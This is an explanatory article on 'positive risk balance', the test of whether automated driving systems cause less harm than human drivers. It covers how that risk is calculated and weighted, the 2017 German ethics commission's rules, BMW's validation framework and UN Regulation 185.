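# Positive Risk Balance as a Test for Deploying Autonomous AI Agents

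## What a positive risk balance is

A positive risk balance is a test for deciding whether a machine may take over a task from people. A system passes if its expected harm is lower than that of the people it replaces, over the same activity. The phrase comes from road traffic, where in everyday terms it means "safer than a human driver." In 2017, a German ethics commission made it a condition for licensing self-driving vehicles.

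The vehicles in question have an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. These systems are Level 3 and above on the scale of the engineering society SAE, which runs up to Level 5 for a car that can drive itself anywhere. Below Level 3, a person still supervises. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that as long as a driver could overrule the machine, the driver's own ability served as a stand-in for the risk that society accepts. Without a driver, somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the obvious way is to compare the machine with the human driver it replaces.

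The stated conditions make up the system's operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances its makers designed it for. Koopman and Widen (2024), an engineer and a legal scholar, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a human operator used to keep a machine inside its limits, but a driverless car has to stay inside them by itself. It also has to respond safely when a sudden change in conditions takes it outside them.

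General-purpose agents are AI systems that use software to carry out many kinds of tasks with little human direction. One agent may sort a person's mail, write and run a program, and pay a bill within an hour. Few of these tasks have records of human error comparable to national crash statistics, so the test is easiest to explain with cars.

### The formula

Take a fixed amount of driving, say a million miles. This is the exposure, the amount of activity over which the analyst counts harm. Now list every kind of event in those miles that could end badly, such as a lorry merging without looking or a child stepping out between parked cars. The expected harm is a sum over all of them:

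*H* = Σ (*e* × *p* × *s*)

Here *e* is the number of times that kind of event comes up in the million miles, *p* is the probability that it ends in harm, and *s* is the severity of the harm. The analyst calculates *H* for human drivers and for the machine, and the balance is positive when the machine's *H* is smaller. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to estimate the machine's risk before it has much of a record. The exposures come from ordinary traffic data, and the crash probabilities and injuries come from computer simulations. The risk is the product of these, summed over every scenario in the operational design domain.

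"The same exposure" means the same miles, not the same emergencies. A machine that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead will meet fewer emergencies than a tailgater on the same road, and its lower *e* rightly counts in its favor in the formula.

*Positive risk balance* (Kauffmann, Fahrenkrog and colleagues at BMW, 2022) uses a simpler version of the formula. It divides the miles driven by the number of collisions and requires the machine to go further between collisions than people do. This is the same as setting every severity to one, so a dented bumper counts as much as a death unless the analyst repeats the calculation for each grade of injury.

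### What the analyst has to settle first

Two analysts can fill in the formula honestly and arrive at opposite signs.

People applying the test may choose different human drivers for comparison. The average driver is the mean of all human driving, including by people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2019, but Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, notes that alcohol played a part in 28% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, excluding them lowers the rate to beat to about 0.8. Some lawmakers prefer the careful and competent driver, who is skilled, attentive, law-abiding and better than average. Kauffmann and colleagues leave the choice open and suggest that the available data may end up deciding it. They are probably right, but the availability of data is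 an odd basis for a moral standard.

Conditions matter about as much. Koopman gives 0.51 deaths per 100 million miles for Massachusetts and 1.73 for South Carolina, and 0.86 for urban roads and 1.65 for rural ones. A robotaxi that killed one person per 100 million city miles would therefore have a lower death rate than the national average but a higher one than human drivers on urban roads. The vehicle matters too, because a new robotaxi has airbags and automatic braking, while much of the human-driven fleet is old. The operational design domain is also not always the right boundary for the comparison. Kauffmann and colleagues imagine a motorway system with a top speed of 130 km/h. A human crash at 180 km/h falls outside that domain, but they include it in the human total because it would not have happened if the system had been driving. This reasoning is sound, and it will usually make the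 test easier to pass.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) reports that people typically state the test in terms of deaths alone, and recommends adding major injuries, minor injuries and perhaps property damage. Industry standards differ on which harms count. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, defines harm as injury to people, while UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also includes harm to property, animals and the environment.

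A risk balance that includes more than one kind of harm needs a way to weigh them against each other. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, found no standard way to do this. They assume a factor of ten between adjacent grades of severity, so a light injury counts as a hundredth of a death. ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), guidance from the British rail regulator, counts a reportable minor injury as a two-hundredth. Suppose a machine causes one more death than human drivers but prevents 150 minor injuries. Under the first weighting, the prevented injuries are equivalent to 1.5 deaths, which outweighs the extra death, so the machine passes. Under the second, they are equivalent to only 0.75 deaths, so it fails.

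The test also depends on how sure anyone needs to be that the machine is safer. At the human rate, a test campaign of 10 million miles should produce 0.11 deaths, so finishing one without a death is almost no evidence of safety. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, a machine three times as deadly as the average driver would still finish such a campaign without a death about 72 times in 100. To conclude with 95% confidence that a machine beats the human rate, its makers would need about 270 million miles without a death. Engineers can also set a target stricter than the human record. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe an example that does this with a safety factor. It comes from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle has no fault but still performs inadequately.

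This kind of evidence goes out of date, because a software update can change the machine. The result also depends on when the risk balance is calculated. Junietz and colleagues reproduce Airbus figures showing that each new generation of airliner started with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already flying, but had the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. A risk balance calculated in the first year would have been negative.

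### Fewer injuries, more of them to pedestrians

Even with all of this settled, a net figure can conceal who gets hurt. The numbers below are invented.

| Serious injuries over the same miles | Human drivers | Machine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 20 | 6 | −70% |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Total | 30 | 18 | −40% |

The machine passes the test comfortably, even though it injures more people outside cars. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers total harm but raises the risk to some group. The definition allows this, and in a discussion of the German recommendation, the University of York accepts that a machine may do slightly worse than a human in some cases if the overall balance stays positive.

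One response is to give pedestrians more weight. In this example, the balance turns negative only if an injured pedestrian counts for more than seven injured occupants. Junietz and colleagues cite research that gives some support for a weight that large. People accepted about ten times less risk when it was involuntary than when it came with a job, and almost any risk when they had chosen it themselves. If pedestrians get a weight of ten, the machine fails, by 126 weighted injuries to 120. But the research measured how much risk people will accept, and it is a stretch to use that as a measure of how much an injury should count.

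In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman thinks weighting is the wrong approach altogether, because any single number lets safety gains for one group offset losses for another. Koopman would instead set a separate limit so that no identifiable group of road users faces substantially more risk than before. But if a regulator rejects the machine in the table for exceeding that limit, 12 more people suffer serious injuries over the same miles.

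A regulator would also have to be sure that the transfer is real. If the table showed trial counts rather than expected values, chance could easily explain the two extra pedestrians. Even the fall from 30 to 18 would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

### Older rules for accepting risk

Engineers had such rules long before robotaxis. Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 lists several besides the positive risk balance and allows others. The choice matters because a system can pass one and fail another.

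The most similar test is GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". It is a French railway rule under which a new system must be at least as safe as a comparable one already in service. If the system in service is a car with a human driver, GAMAB is almost the same test as a positive risk balance, except that equal safety is enough to pass. The two tests can give different results once automated fleets exist. A new robotaxi that is safer than human drivers but more dangerous than last year's robotaxi has a positive risk balance but fails GAMAB if the older robotaxi is the reference.

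French practice also restricts which risk reductions can offset which risk increases. Under STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), an official guide that uses the rule's current name, a designer cannot offset a higher risk of derailment or fire with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians. The designer also cannot count the safety gained when travellers switch from the roads to a new tramway, because almost any tramway would look safe compared with car traffic, and standards would fall. A positive risk balance alone does not impose these restrictions.

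Minimum endogenous mortality limits a system's risk without comparing it to human performance. Death rates are lowest at about age ten, and under this rule no single technical system may add more than a twentieth of that lowest rate to anyone's risk. Using recent mortality figures, Junietz and colleagues put the ceiling at about 2.5 deaths per million people per year. American road traffic killed 110 per million in 2019. An automated fleet that took over all of that driving and halved the deaths would have an excellent risk balance, but its death rate would be 22 times the ceiling. A system with a negative risk balance can also meet the ceiling, because the rule counts risk per person rather than per mile. Someone who rides only 100 miles a year in a machine twice as deadly as the average driver runs a yearly risk of about 2.2 in a million, which is under the ceiling.

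British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". According to ORR, which uses a near-identical legal phrase, this means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual two thresholds: above the upper one the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and between the two the cost test applies. Junietz and colleagues put the upper threshold at roughly one death per 10,000 people per year, about the risk of dying on the road, and the lower at one per 10 million, about the risk from lightning. A machine that causes half as much harm as people do fails this test if a cheap extra sensor would halve that harm again. The test could also pass a machine somewhat worse than people, provided its risk stays below the upper threshold and the cost of every remaining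 improvement is grossly disproportionate.

### Necessary, sufficient or mandatory

People who agree on the sums may still disagree about what follows from them.

The German commission wrote that licensing is not justifiable "unless" the system promises less harm than human driving, which makes a positive balance a necessary condition. Koopman also treats it as one requirement among several, alongside obeying the rules of the road and not shifting risk onto a vulnerable group. Another requirement is the absence of unreasonable risk, which means that all remaining risk must be judged acceptable whether or not humans do worse. Koopman argues that in practice regulators apply that standard by looking for specific defects, which is why the comparison with human drivers is useful. If every car in a city drove as well as an average 18-year-old, there might be no defect to recall, but the streets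 would be more dangerous than they are now. Junietz and colleagues conclude that nobody can demonstrate the required safety statistically before a system is on the market, so a regulator who insisted on such proof would never license anything.

If the test is sufficient, a positive balance is enough to allow the machine in the table on the road. Koopman and Widen observe that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise made a positive balance the main criterion in their public case for safety, but they reject it as a sole criterion, partly because a fair human baseline is so hard to establish. The best argument for treating the test as sufficient, which the table illustrates, is that each further requirement can keep out a system that would have prevented injuries.

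Koopman reports that some proponents go further and speak of a moral imperative to deploy the technology, which would make a positive balance a reason to require it. The test alone does not justify such a requirement. It compares driverless cars only with human-driven ones, and buses and trains are safer per passenger-mile than both. It also assumes that people travel the same number of miles, but cheap driverless rides would probably lead them to travel more. If harm per mile fell by 20% and people travelled 30% more miles, the balance would be positive but total harm would rise by 4%.

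## The German ethics commission of 2017 and the industry's method

In July 2016 Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission "to develop the necessary ethical guidelines" for automated and connected driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge at the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other thirteen members included philosophers, lawyers and engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Luetge, a business ethicist on the commission, wrote in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that a broad code of ethics for automated driving had rarely if ever preceded regulation.

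The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held five plenary meetings, questioned outside experts and took test drives in experimental cars. In June 2017 it published 20 rules and the reasoning behind them. The rules mainly concern automation Levels 4 and 5, and the members accepted that much of the technology they were judging was not yet ready for the market.

### The rules about harm

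Rule 2 contains the positive risk balance. The commission accepted licensing only if a system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", and it named complete prevention of harm as the goal. The rule puts the protection of people above all other utilitarian considerations, so cheaper or more comfortable journeys cannot make up for extra injuries. A new system has no record yet, so an authority has to judge what it "promises" from a forecast.

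The rule does not specify which human drivers the system has to be safer than. Later in the report, the commission wrote that automated functions must be "statistically safer than human drivers" before anyone deploys them. It then asked, but did not answer, how much safer they have to be for society to accept them and which methods would give reliable confidence.

Rule 3 makes the state responsible for licensing and monitoring. Under the same rule, "technologically unavoidable residual risks" are no reason to keep automated driving off the roads if the balance of risks is "fundamentally positive". Because the risks must be unavoidable, a manufacturer cannot use a good overall record to excuse a hazard that it could have removed. The German original, reprinted in the federal government's paper to parliament (Bundesregierung, 2017), uses *grundsätzlich* for "fundamentally". In legal German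 this usually means "in principle" and leaves room for exceptions, so it is looser than the English word. On that reading, a system may do worse than people in some situations, and it does not need an especially large margin overall.

Rule 5 requires the technology to prevent accidents "wherever this is practically possible". Like the British requirement to take reasonably practicable precautions, this can rule out a car even if it does less harm than human drivers. The commission lists ways to prevent dangerous situations, such as restricting cars to controllable roads, improving their sensors and brakes, and warning people at risk. It also wants cars to drive defensively and to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, whom a test based on total harm would not specifically protect.

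Rule 14 sets another limit, which cannot be expressed as an average. Under this rule, automated driving is justifiable only if attacks and innate weaknesses in the system do not cause enough harm to permanently destroy confidence in road transport. A fleet could have an excellent safety record for years and still fail this test if one hacker could crash every car at once.

Under rule 6, making highly automated driving available "may be socially and ethically mandated" if it can reduce harm. The same rule calls it "ethically questionable" to force people to use the systems, or to make them practically inescapable, if that means submitting to technological imperatives. The transport ministry's summary of the findings, which iMOVE Australia reproduces, went further, saying that automated driving "is an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. Under that wording, causing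 fewer accidents becomes a reason to deploy rather than a condition for a licence. The government's paper to parliament kept the commission's more cautious "may be".

Rule 9 covers accidents that a car can no longer avoid. It forbids any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule. The rule also forbids those who take part in creating mobility risks from sacrificing people who do not.

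Rules 2 and 9 seem at first to conflict. The risk balance in Rule 2 weighs the injuries a machine causes some people against the injuries it spares others, while Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another.

### The vaccination argument

The commission's answer is in part IV, section 1.6 of the report. It starts from a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to save a larger number of people elsewhere. Doing so would reduce the innocent people on board to mere instruments. The commission accepted this ruling but thought that programming a car was different. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

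1. Engineers program a car before anyone knows who will be in a collision.
2. Suppose that the programming lowers the risk to every single road user in equal measure.
3. Then, before the collision, the programming is in everyone's interest, including that of the people who will later be its victims.
4. Choosing it therefore does not violate anyone's human dignity, which the German constitution protects.

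The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, and everyone has an interest in lowering the overall risk of infection. In the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Luetge drew the same contrast with the airliner, which carries real, identifiable people, whereas the engineers do not know who the victims will be.

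The commission refused to take the argument further. It classed any killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong and said that a car may not sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several others. Its members did not fully agree about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible.

The argument is about how to program a car for a crash, but it is also the best available defense of rule 2, because an authority licenses a system before anyone knows who the victims will be. The second premise then becomes a demanding condition on licensing.

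"In equal measure" could mean by the same amount or by the same proportion. Reducing everyone's risk by the same amount is often impossible. If one person's yearly risk of dying on the road is 50 in a million and another's is 5 in a million, no system can reduce both by 10 in a million, though it could halve both. The argument doesn't require even equal proportions, since someone whose risk falls by a tenth while other people's risk halves still has a reason to prefer the new system. They may complain that the gains are unfairly distributed, but not that the system sacrificed their interests.

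What the argument does need is that nobody's risk rises. If *r* is a person's risk with human drivers and *r′* is the same person's risk with the machine, the two requirements are:

- Positive risk balance: Σ *r′* < Σ *r*
- Vaccination argument: *r′* < *r* for every person

The second implies the first, but not the other way round. The invented machine cut serious injuries to vehicle occupants by 70% but raised those to pedestrians by 20%, so someone who walks everywhere is worse off under it even before any collision happens. Although the engineers cannot name the people it will injure, they know which group's risk goes up, and people generally know whether they belong to that group. The argument fails because the machine was never in this person's interest.

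It does not fail for most people, because most people both walk and ride. Let *w* be the share of someone's present risk that comes from being on foot. With the machine, their total risk is 1.2*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) times what it was. Their risk falls if *w* is below seven ninths, or about 78%. Someone who walks to the station but drives at weekends is therefore probably safer, while the risk to someone who never gets into a car rises by 20%.

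Vaccines can have the same problem, since one that protects nearly everybody may be dangerous for a person with a severe allergy. But a doctor can exempt that person from the vaccine, while nobody can exempt a pedestrian from the cars on their street. Rule 5, which protects vulnerable road users, also counts against the machine. The last sentence of rule 9 might too, although the commission did not define "uninvolved", and a pedestrian crossing a road is arguably taking part in traffic.

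A regulator could still license the machine under the wording of rule 2 because total injuries fall. But the commission did not think that a lower total alone could justify harming someone, so a regulator who accepts its reasoning has to ask for injury figures for each group.

### Whether human driving could become wrong

Human drivers also impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. Philosophers mostly regard this as acceptable. Bhargava and Berkey write in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that philosophers often use driving as the standard example of a permissible risk, and commonly consider a theory refuted if it forbids driving. The usual defense is that deaths and injuries are an unavoidable result of travelling by car. If a safer machine is on sale, many of those deaths and injuries become avoidable.

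Bhargava and Berkey argue that driving a conventional car would become wrong if autonomous vehicles were as easy to get, cost about the same, were as effective and reliable for the purposes people use cars for, and imposed less risk of death and injury on other people. The argument covers only Level 5 vehicles, which need no human attention anywhere.

It relies on the principle that if two ways of reaching the same goal are equally available, effective and burdensome, but one puts others at significantly higher risk, a person must not choose the riskier one. Bhargava and Berkey think that any plausible view would count even a 5% or 10% increase in risk as significant when it falls on a large population. Their main support is that drunk driving is wrong even though avoiding it means finding a sober driver or waiting. Switching to an autonomous car is less trouble than that, because the person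 can still leave whenever they like. They also cite Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, who wrote in 2017 that a human driver would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot" once autonomous cars were safer.

Some people would lose the pleasure of driving. Bhargava and Berkey reply that this loss is modest, that racetracks would remain, and that nobody excuses drunk drivers because they enjoy drinking. A harder objection is that public transport is already safer, so the principle seems to forbid much of today's driving. They answer that timetables, crowds and longer journeys often make it a worse and more burdensome way to travel. That is true of many trips, but hardly of a commute with a fast, frequent train. They do accept that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong today.

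The fourth condition differs from a positive risk balance because it counts only the risk to other people. A machine can achieve a positive balance by protecting its own passengers. If the invented machine mostly prevents injuries to its own passengers, a person who refuses to use it and keeps driving exposes pedestrians to less risk than the machine would. Under Bhargava and Berkey's argument, this person has no duty to switch.

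They also defend a ban on making and selling new conventional cars for public roads, again comparing it to compulsory vaccination. They do not want an immediate ban on driving existing ones, since many people could not afford to replace them. During the transition, governments could offer tax credits for autonomous cars, tax conventional ones or buy them back.

The commission held that a general gain in safety could not by itself justify making automated driving mandatory. It wrote that autonomy includes the freedom to make objectively unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively, and that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". The German government also stated in its action plan that nobody may be forced to use these systems. Luetge reported that engineers had told the commission that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene, but he still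 maintained that people must be able to switch the automation off.

This reply is persuasive about risks that people take with their own lives but weaker about risks to others. Aggressive driving is an odd example of a freedom worth protecting, because other people get hurt. The commission had also used compulsory vaccination to defend its view of crash programming, so it needs to explain why the state may compel people to be vaccinated but not to give up driving. One possible reason is that giving up driving changes daily life far more than an injection does.

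The disagreement is partly about law and partly about morality. The commission objects to the state forcing people to stop driving, but a person could share that objection and still think they ought to stop.

### From a condition to an example

The industry took up the commission's phrase. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper by a group of carmakers and suppliers that included BMW, proposed ways to design and test Level 3 and Level 4 systems so as to demonstrate a positive risk balance.

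The European Commission formed an independent expert group in 2019. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), made 20 recommendations on subjects including road safety, privacy, fairness and responsibility. On road safety, the experts asked for an objective baseline drawn from vehicles without automation, consistent measures of safety, and new methods for continuously monitoring automated vehicles. The German rule concerns the safety expected of a system before it is licensed, and the European experts also wanted someone to check whether the system later met that expectation.

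In December 2020, the standards body ISO published ISO/TR 4804, which describes steps for developing and validating automated driving systems. BMW's researchers count it among the documents that call for proof of a positive risk balance. But as a technical report, it gave information and did not set requirements.

Its successor, ISO/TS 5083, replaced it in April 2025 and does set requirements. The contents of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) include a part on defining the criteria for acceptable risk. It begins with objectives, followed by requirements and recommendations, and then lists five "example solutions", one of which is "quantitative risk balance". A developer who follows the specification therefore has to define what risk is acceptable, but comparing the system with human drivers, as the positive risk balance does, is only one way to do it.

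ISO's November 2024 draft, *Road vehicles* (2024), defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk as unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The draft has no separate entry for positive risk balance. It mentions "as low as reasonably practicable" as another possible criterion. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, which excludes property damage. It also exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when the specification came out.

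In eight years, positive risk balance had gone from a condition for licensing to an optional example. A developer can now set a limit on risk even where data on human drivers are poor, but a system could meet that limit without anyone showing that it is safer than the drivers it replaces. Binding rules come from instruments such as UN Regulation 185 and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, not from ISO specifications.

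### BMW's framework

The commission did not explain how to calculate the balance. When its report came out, an expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* said that others had already described many of the rules as rather abstract ideals, and that achieving them would take a lot of work. BMW researchers did some of that work in two papers published in 2022 and 2023.

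Their summary of the rule differs slightly from the original. They took the commission to require proof that a system causes fewer collisions than human drivers, whereas Rule 2 requires only the promise of less harm. Their reading is therefore stricter about evidence, but it leaves out severity, and a system could have fewer collisions that are more severe.

The 2022 paper derives requirements for a method from the commission's report. The method should give the public clear information, cope with many unknowns, combine numbers with qualitative judgment and leave out the monetary cost of accidents. The paper then reviews how other industries approve risky products. Some procedures, such as those for chemicals and medical devices, did not fit because they took money into account. Aviation's did not fit either, because pilots continue to monitor the autopilot, whereas a driver eventually becomes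 a passenger.

The closest match was European drug regulation. Drug companies and carmakers both have limited evidence before launch, test in stages and must keep watching for rare harms afterwards. The researchers borrowed PrOACT-URL, a procedure named after the initials of its eight steps, from a project that the European Medicines Agency funded.

| Step | What it involves for an automated car |
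|---|---|
| Problem | Describe the system, where it will drive, and which crashes and people it could affect |
| Objectives | Set the goals: do better than human drivers, and avoid more risk than the system creates |
| Alternatives | Describe safety on the same roads without the system |
| Consequences | Estimate the good and bad effects of each option |
| Trade-offs | Weigh those effects, for instance in a company committee |
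| Uncertainty | Report the weaknesses of the data and models, and how far they reduce the benefit |
| Risk tolerance | Decide how much remaining risk to accept |
| Linked decisions | Check the decision against past ones and consider the precedent it sets |

The manufacturer carries out the first six steps and the licensing authority the last two. BMW's researchers added a stage in which the manufacturer monitors the cars on the road and improves the system. This framework organizes the argument but does not produce a number. The company that wants to sell the car also does the weighing, so the authority's review has to be a real check.

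### Setting the target and testing against it

To set a target for the average distance between collisions, the researchers used German motorway crashes that involved at least one passenger car, regardless of who was at fault. The figures for distance driven were partly guesswork, because the researchers had to extrapolate from the last detailed survey, from 2014.

Fatal crashes are so rare that the result jumps around from year to year. The distance between them ranged from 591 to 782 million km. A company that started work in a bad year would have a much easier target than one that started in a good year. To avoid this, the researchers average five years and then add two standard deviations, a measure of how much the yearly figures vary:

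Target distance = average distance + 2 × standard deviation

They recommend another safety factor to allow for uncertainty about the system's design. They do not specify the factor's size, but mention that drug regulators use a factor of ten for some uncertainties about doses.

The human driving record they use reflects guardrails and driver assistance as well as the skill of drivers. A European research project assumed that 7.5% of cars on the road had automatic emergency braking. As that share grows, the record will improve, and automated cars will have to be safer to beat it.

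Once the engineers have a target, they divide it among the situations the car will meet. For example, they limit how many crashes per hour of driving the system may have when another car changes lanes in front of it. During development they check these limits with computer models that estimate how often faults and difficult situations will combine to cause a crash.

Road tests cannot establish before launch whether the risk balance is positive. The 2022 paper gives the example of a company that sells 5,000 automated cars a year, each driving itself 5,000 km a year on motorways. After five years, the fleet would have had about 280 collisions at the human rate, 33 of them with injuries. It would have covered about 310 million km, at most about half the distance that human drivers cover between fatal crashes. The researchers therefore rely mainly on simulation.

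The researchers generate many new situations by drawing speeds, distances and other starting conditions at random from realistic ranges. They run each situation with the automated system and again with a computer model of a human driver. Replaying recorded crashes would not be enough, because the German database of reconstructed crashes covers only about five seconds of each one, and an automated car needs longer than that to settle into its own speed and distance from other traffic. Given that time, it might never get into the same danger.

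The 2023 paper demonstrates the whole process on a hypothetical Level 3 system for motorways. The system drives at up to 130 km/h, does not change lanes, and brakes gently to a stop in its own lane if the driver ignores a request to take over. The researchers ran short simulations to see how often dangerous situations end in a crash, and longer ones to see how often those situations arise. Both matter because an automated car can prevent crashes by handling dangerous situations better or by getting into fewer of them.

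The system had far fewer rear-end collisions than the simulated human. Its collision risk was 57.3% lower when another car cut in, 29.2% lower when the speed limit dropped, and 11.5% lower when it passed a motorway entrance. It encountered fewer rear-end and lane-change conflicts, but more cars cut in front of it because it kept a larger gap. After weighting the results by how common each type of conflict is in German accident statistics, the researchers calculated that it would have 31.8% fewer crashes. They concluded that the system would probably achieve a positive risk balance.

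This means the machine would travel about 47% further between crashes than the simulated human. That margin is useful, but it would be far too small if a regulator insisted on an extra factor of ten. It also depends on how realistic the simulated human is, and it overstates the machine's advantage if the simulated human crashes more often than real drivers do.

The system did worse in some scenarios than the total suggests. When it approached the end of a traffic jam or met a pedestrian crossing the motorway, its collision rate was about the same as the human driver's or slightly higher. Its collisions with the pedestrian were less severe, so the harm to pedestrians may still have fallen. But a count of collisions does not measure that harm, and the published total does not separate pedestrians from people in cars. Applying the vaccination argument to this system would require separate figures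 for the harm to each group.

The system also crashed more often when it had to stop in its lane and the driver never took over. The researchers expect this to matter little, because other safeguards should make such stops very rare. Accident statistics cannot confirm this, since human drivers do not normally make these stops. The researchers also did not check whether the more frequent cut-ins were as dangerous as those human drivers face.

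After launch, data from real crashes will gradually replace the simulation. Serious crashes are rare, so the researchers propose recording near misses in the meantime, although they acknowledge that nobody fully understands how near misses relate to accidents. Manufacturers will also need crash data from ordinary cars over the same period, or they will have no current baseline.

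## UN Regulation 185 and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The German commission wanted automated cars to do better than human drivers but didn't specify which drivers. Binding rules written since then mostly use a careful and competent driver as the benchmark. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, but it is harder to measure because crash statistics cover everyone on the road. Regulators therefore have to decide how a manufacturer could show that its machine drives as well as such a driver.

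### Two earlier regulations

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car within its lane while the driver does something else. It sets numerical requirements where possible. For example, the text on Lexploria, a legal research site, requires a car travelling at 60 km/h to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 meters, behind the vehicle ahead. In conditions that the numbers do not cover, the system must limit the danger at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

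The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, relies on the absence of unreasonable risk. Under its fifth recital, manufacturers should document that a system, over its whole lifetime and in every relevant scenario, poses no unreasonable danger to the people inside the vehicle or to anyone else on the road.

People who agree that a car must be "safe" may therefore expect different things from it. A crash that no careful driver could have avoided does not count against the car if the standard is a careful driver, but it may if the standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, for instance because a cheap extra sensor would have prevented the crash.

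Even a comparison with existing traffic can produce a weak safety target if the data are poor. In comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) said that a manufacturer of a valet-parking system could make car parks more dangerous than they are now if it took its target from decades-old national figures for several kinds of vehicle. ETSC wanted targets to use recent data for the same service and area, and to be stricter than the current safety record.

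### A careful driver "as a general concept"

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. The technical requirements are the same in both, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. Under Regulation 185, an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle and other participating countries recognize the approval. The global regulation has no such effect by itself. Each country decides whether to write all or part of it into national law, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

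The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, quotes Regulation 185's requirement that, "as a general concept", a system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, the system must also not create unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. Regulation 185 thus combines the ideas behind the two earlier regulations, and a system can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, a car might match a careful driver overall but regularly fail to recognize people in wheelchairs. If the manufacturer could easily fix this, the remaining risk would be hard to call reasonable.

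The phrase "general concept" leaves much for the manufacturer to decide. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would have to explain how they define the careful driver and how they apply that definition. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes a fuller version from July. Under that version, manufacturers could compare the machine with a reference driver, check its behavior, or do both, and no single approach is presumed better. It also calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers.

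A reference driver could be a computer model of an attentive person with a fixed reaction time. It could also be based on crash records from which the manufacturer has removed bad drivers. The more bad drivers the manufacturer removes, the lower the injury rate its vehicle has to beat. A manufacturer that removed only drunk drivers would have an easier target than one that also removed speeding and distracted drivers, and it could still describe the remaining drivers as careful.

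The behavioral approach starts from a list of what careful drivers do. The Department for Transport reports that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering this approach for lane keeping systems. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. This definition is much more concrete than the UN clause, and it sets a standard well above the skill of most people with a licence.

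The manufacturer has to defend its choices in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. For example, it might claim that its car avoids pedestrians at night as reliably as a careful driver, argue that this follows from how early the car detects them and how hard it brakes, and support this with simulations and track tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the type-approval authority reviews the case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may review it under the global regulation.

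Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a technology that engineers build in many different ways, but it also means that how strict the rules are in practice depends on how willing each authority is to reject a weak safety case.

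After launch, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report how they perform. Researchers are looking for warning signs that appear before serious injuries do. In October 2026, the European Commission presented results from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, a measure of the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and a measure of the time left before a collision would do so 83% of the time. But a risk balance requires predicting how many injuries a fleet will cause, which is harder than telling a crash from normal driving.

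### When Regulation 185 takes effect

UN News reported in June, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, that the rules should enter into force in about a month, but the British government expected them to do so in early 2027.

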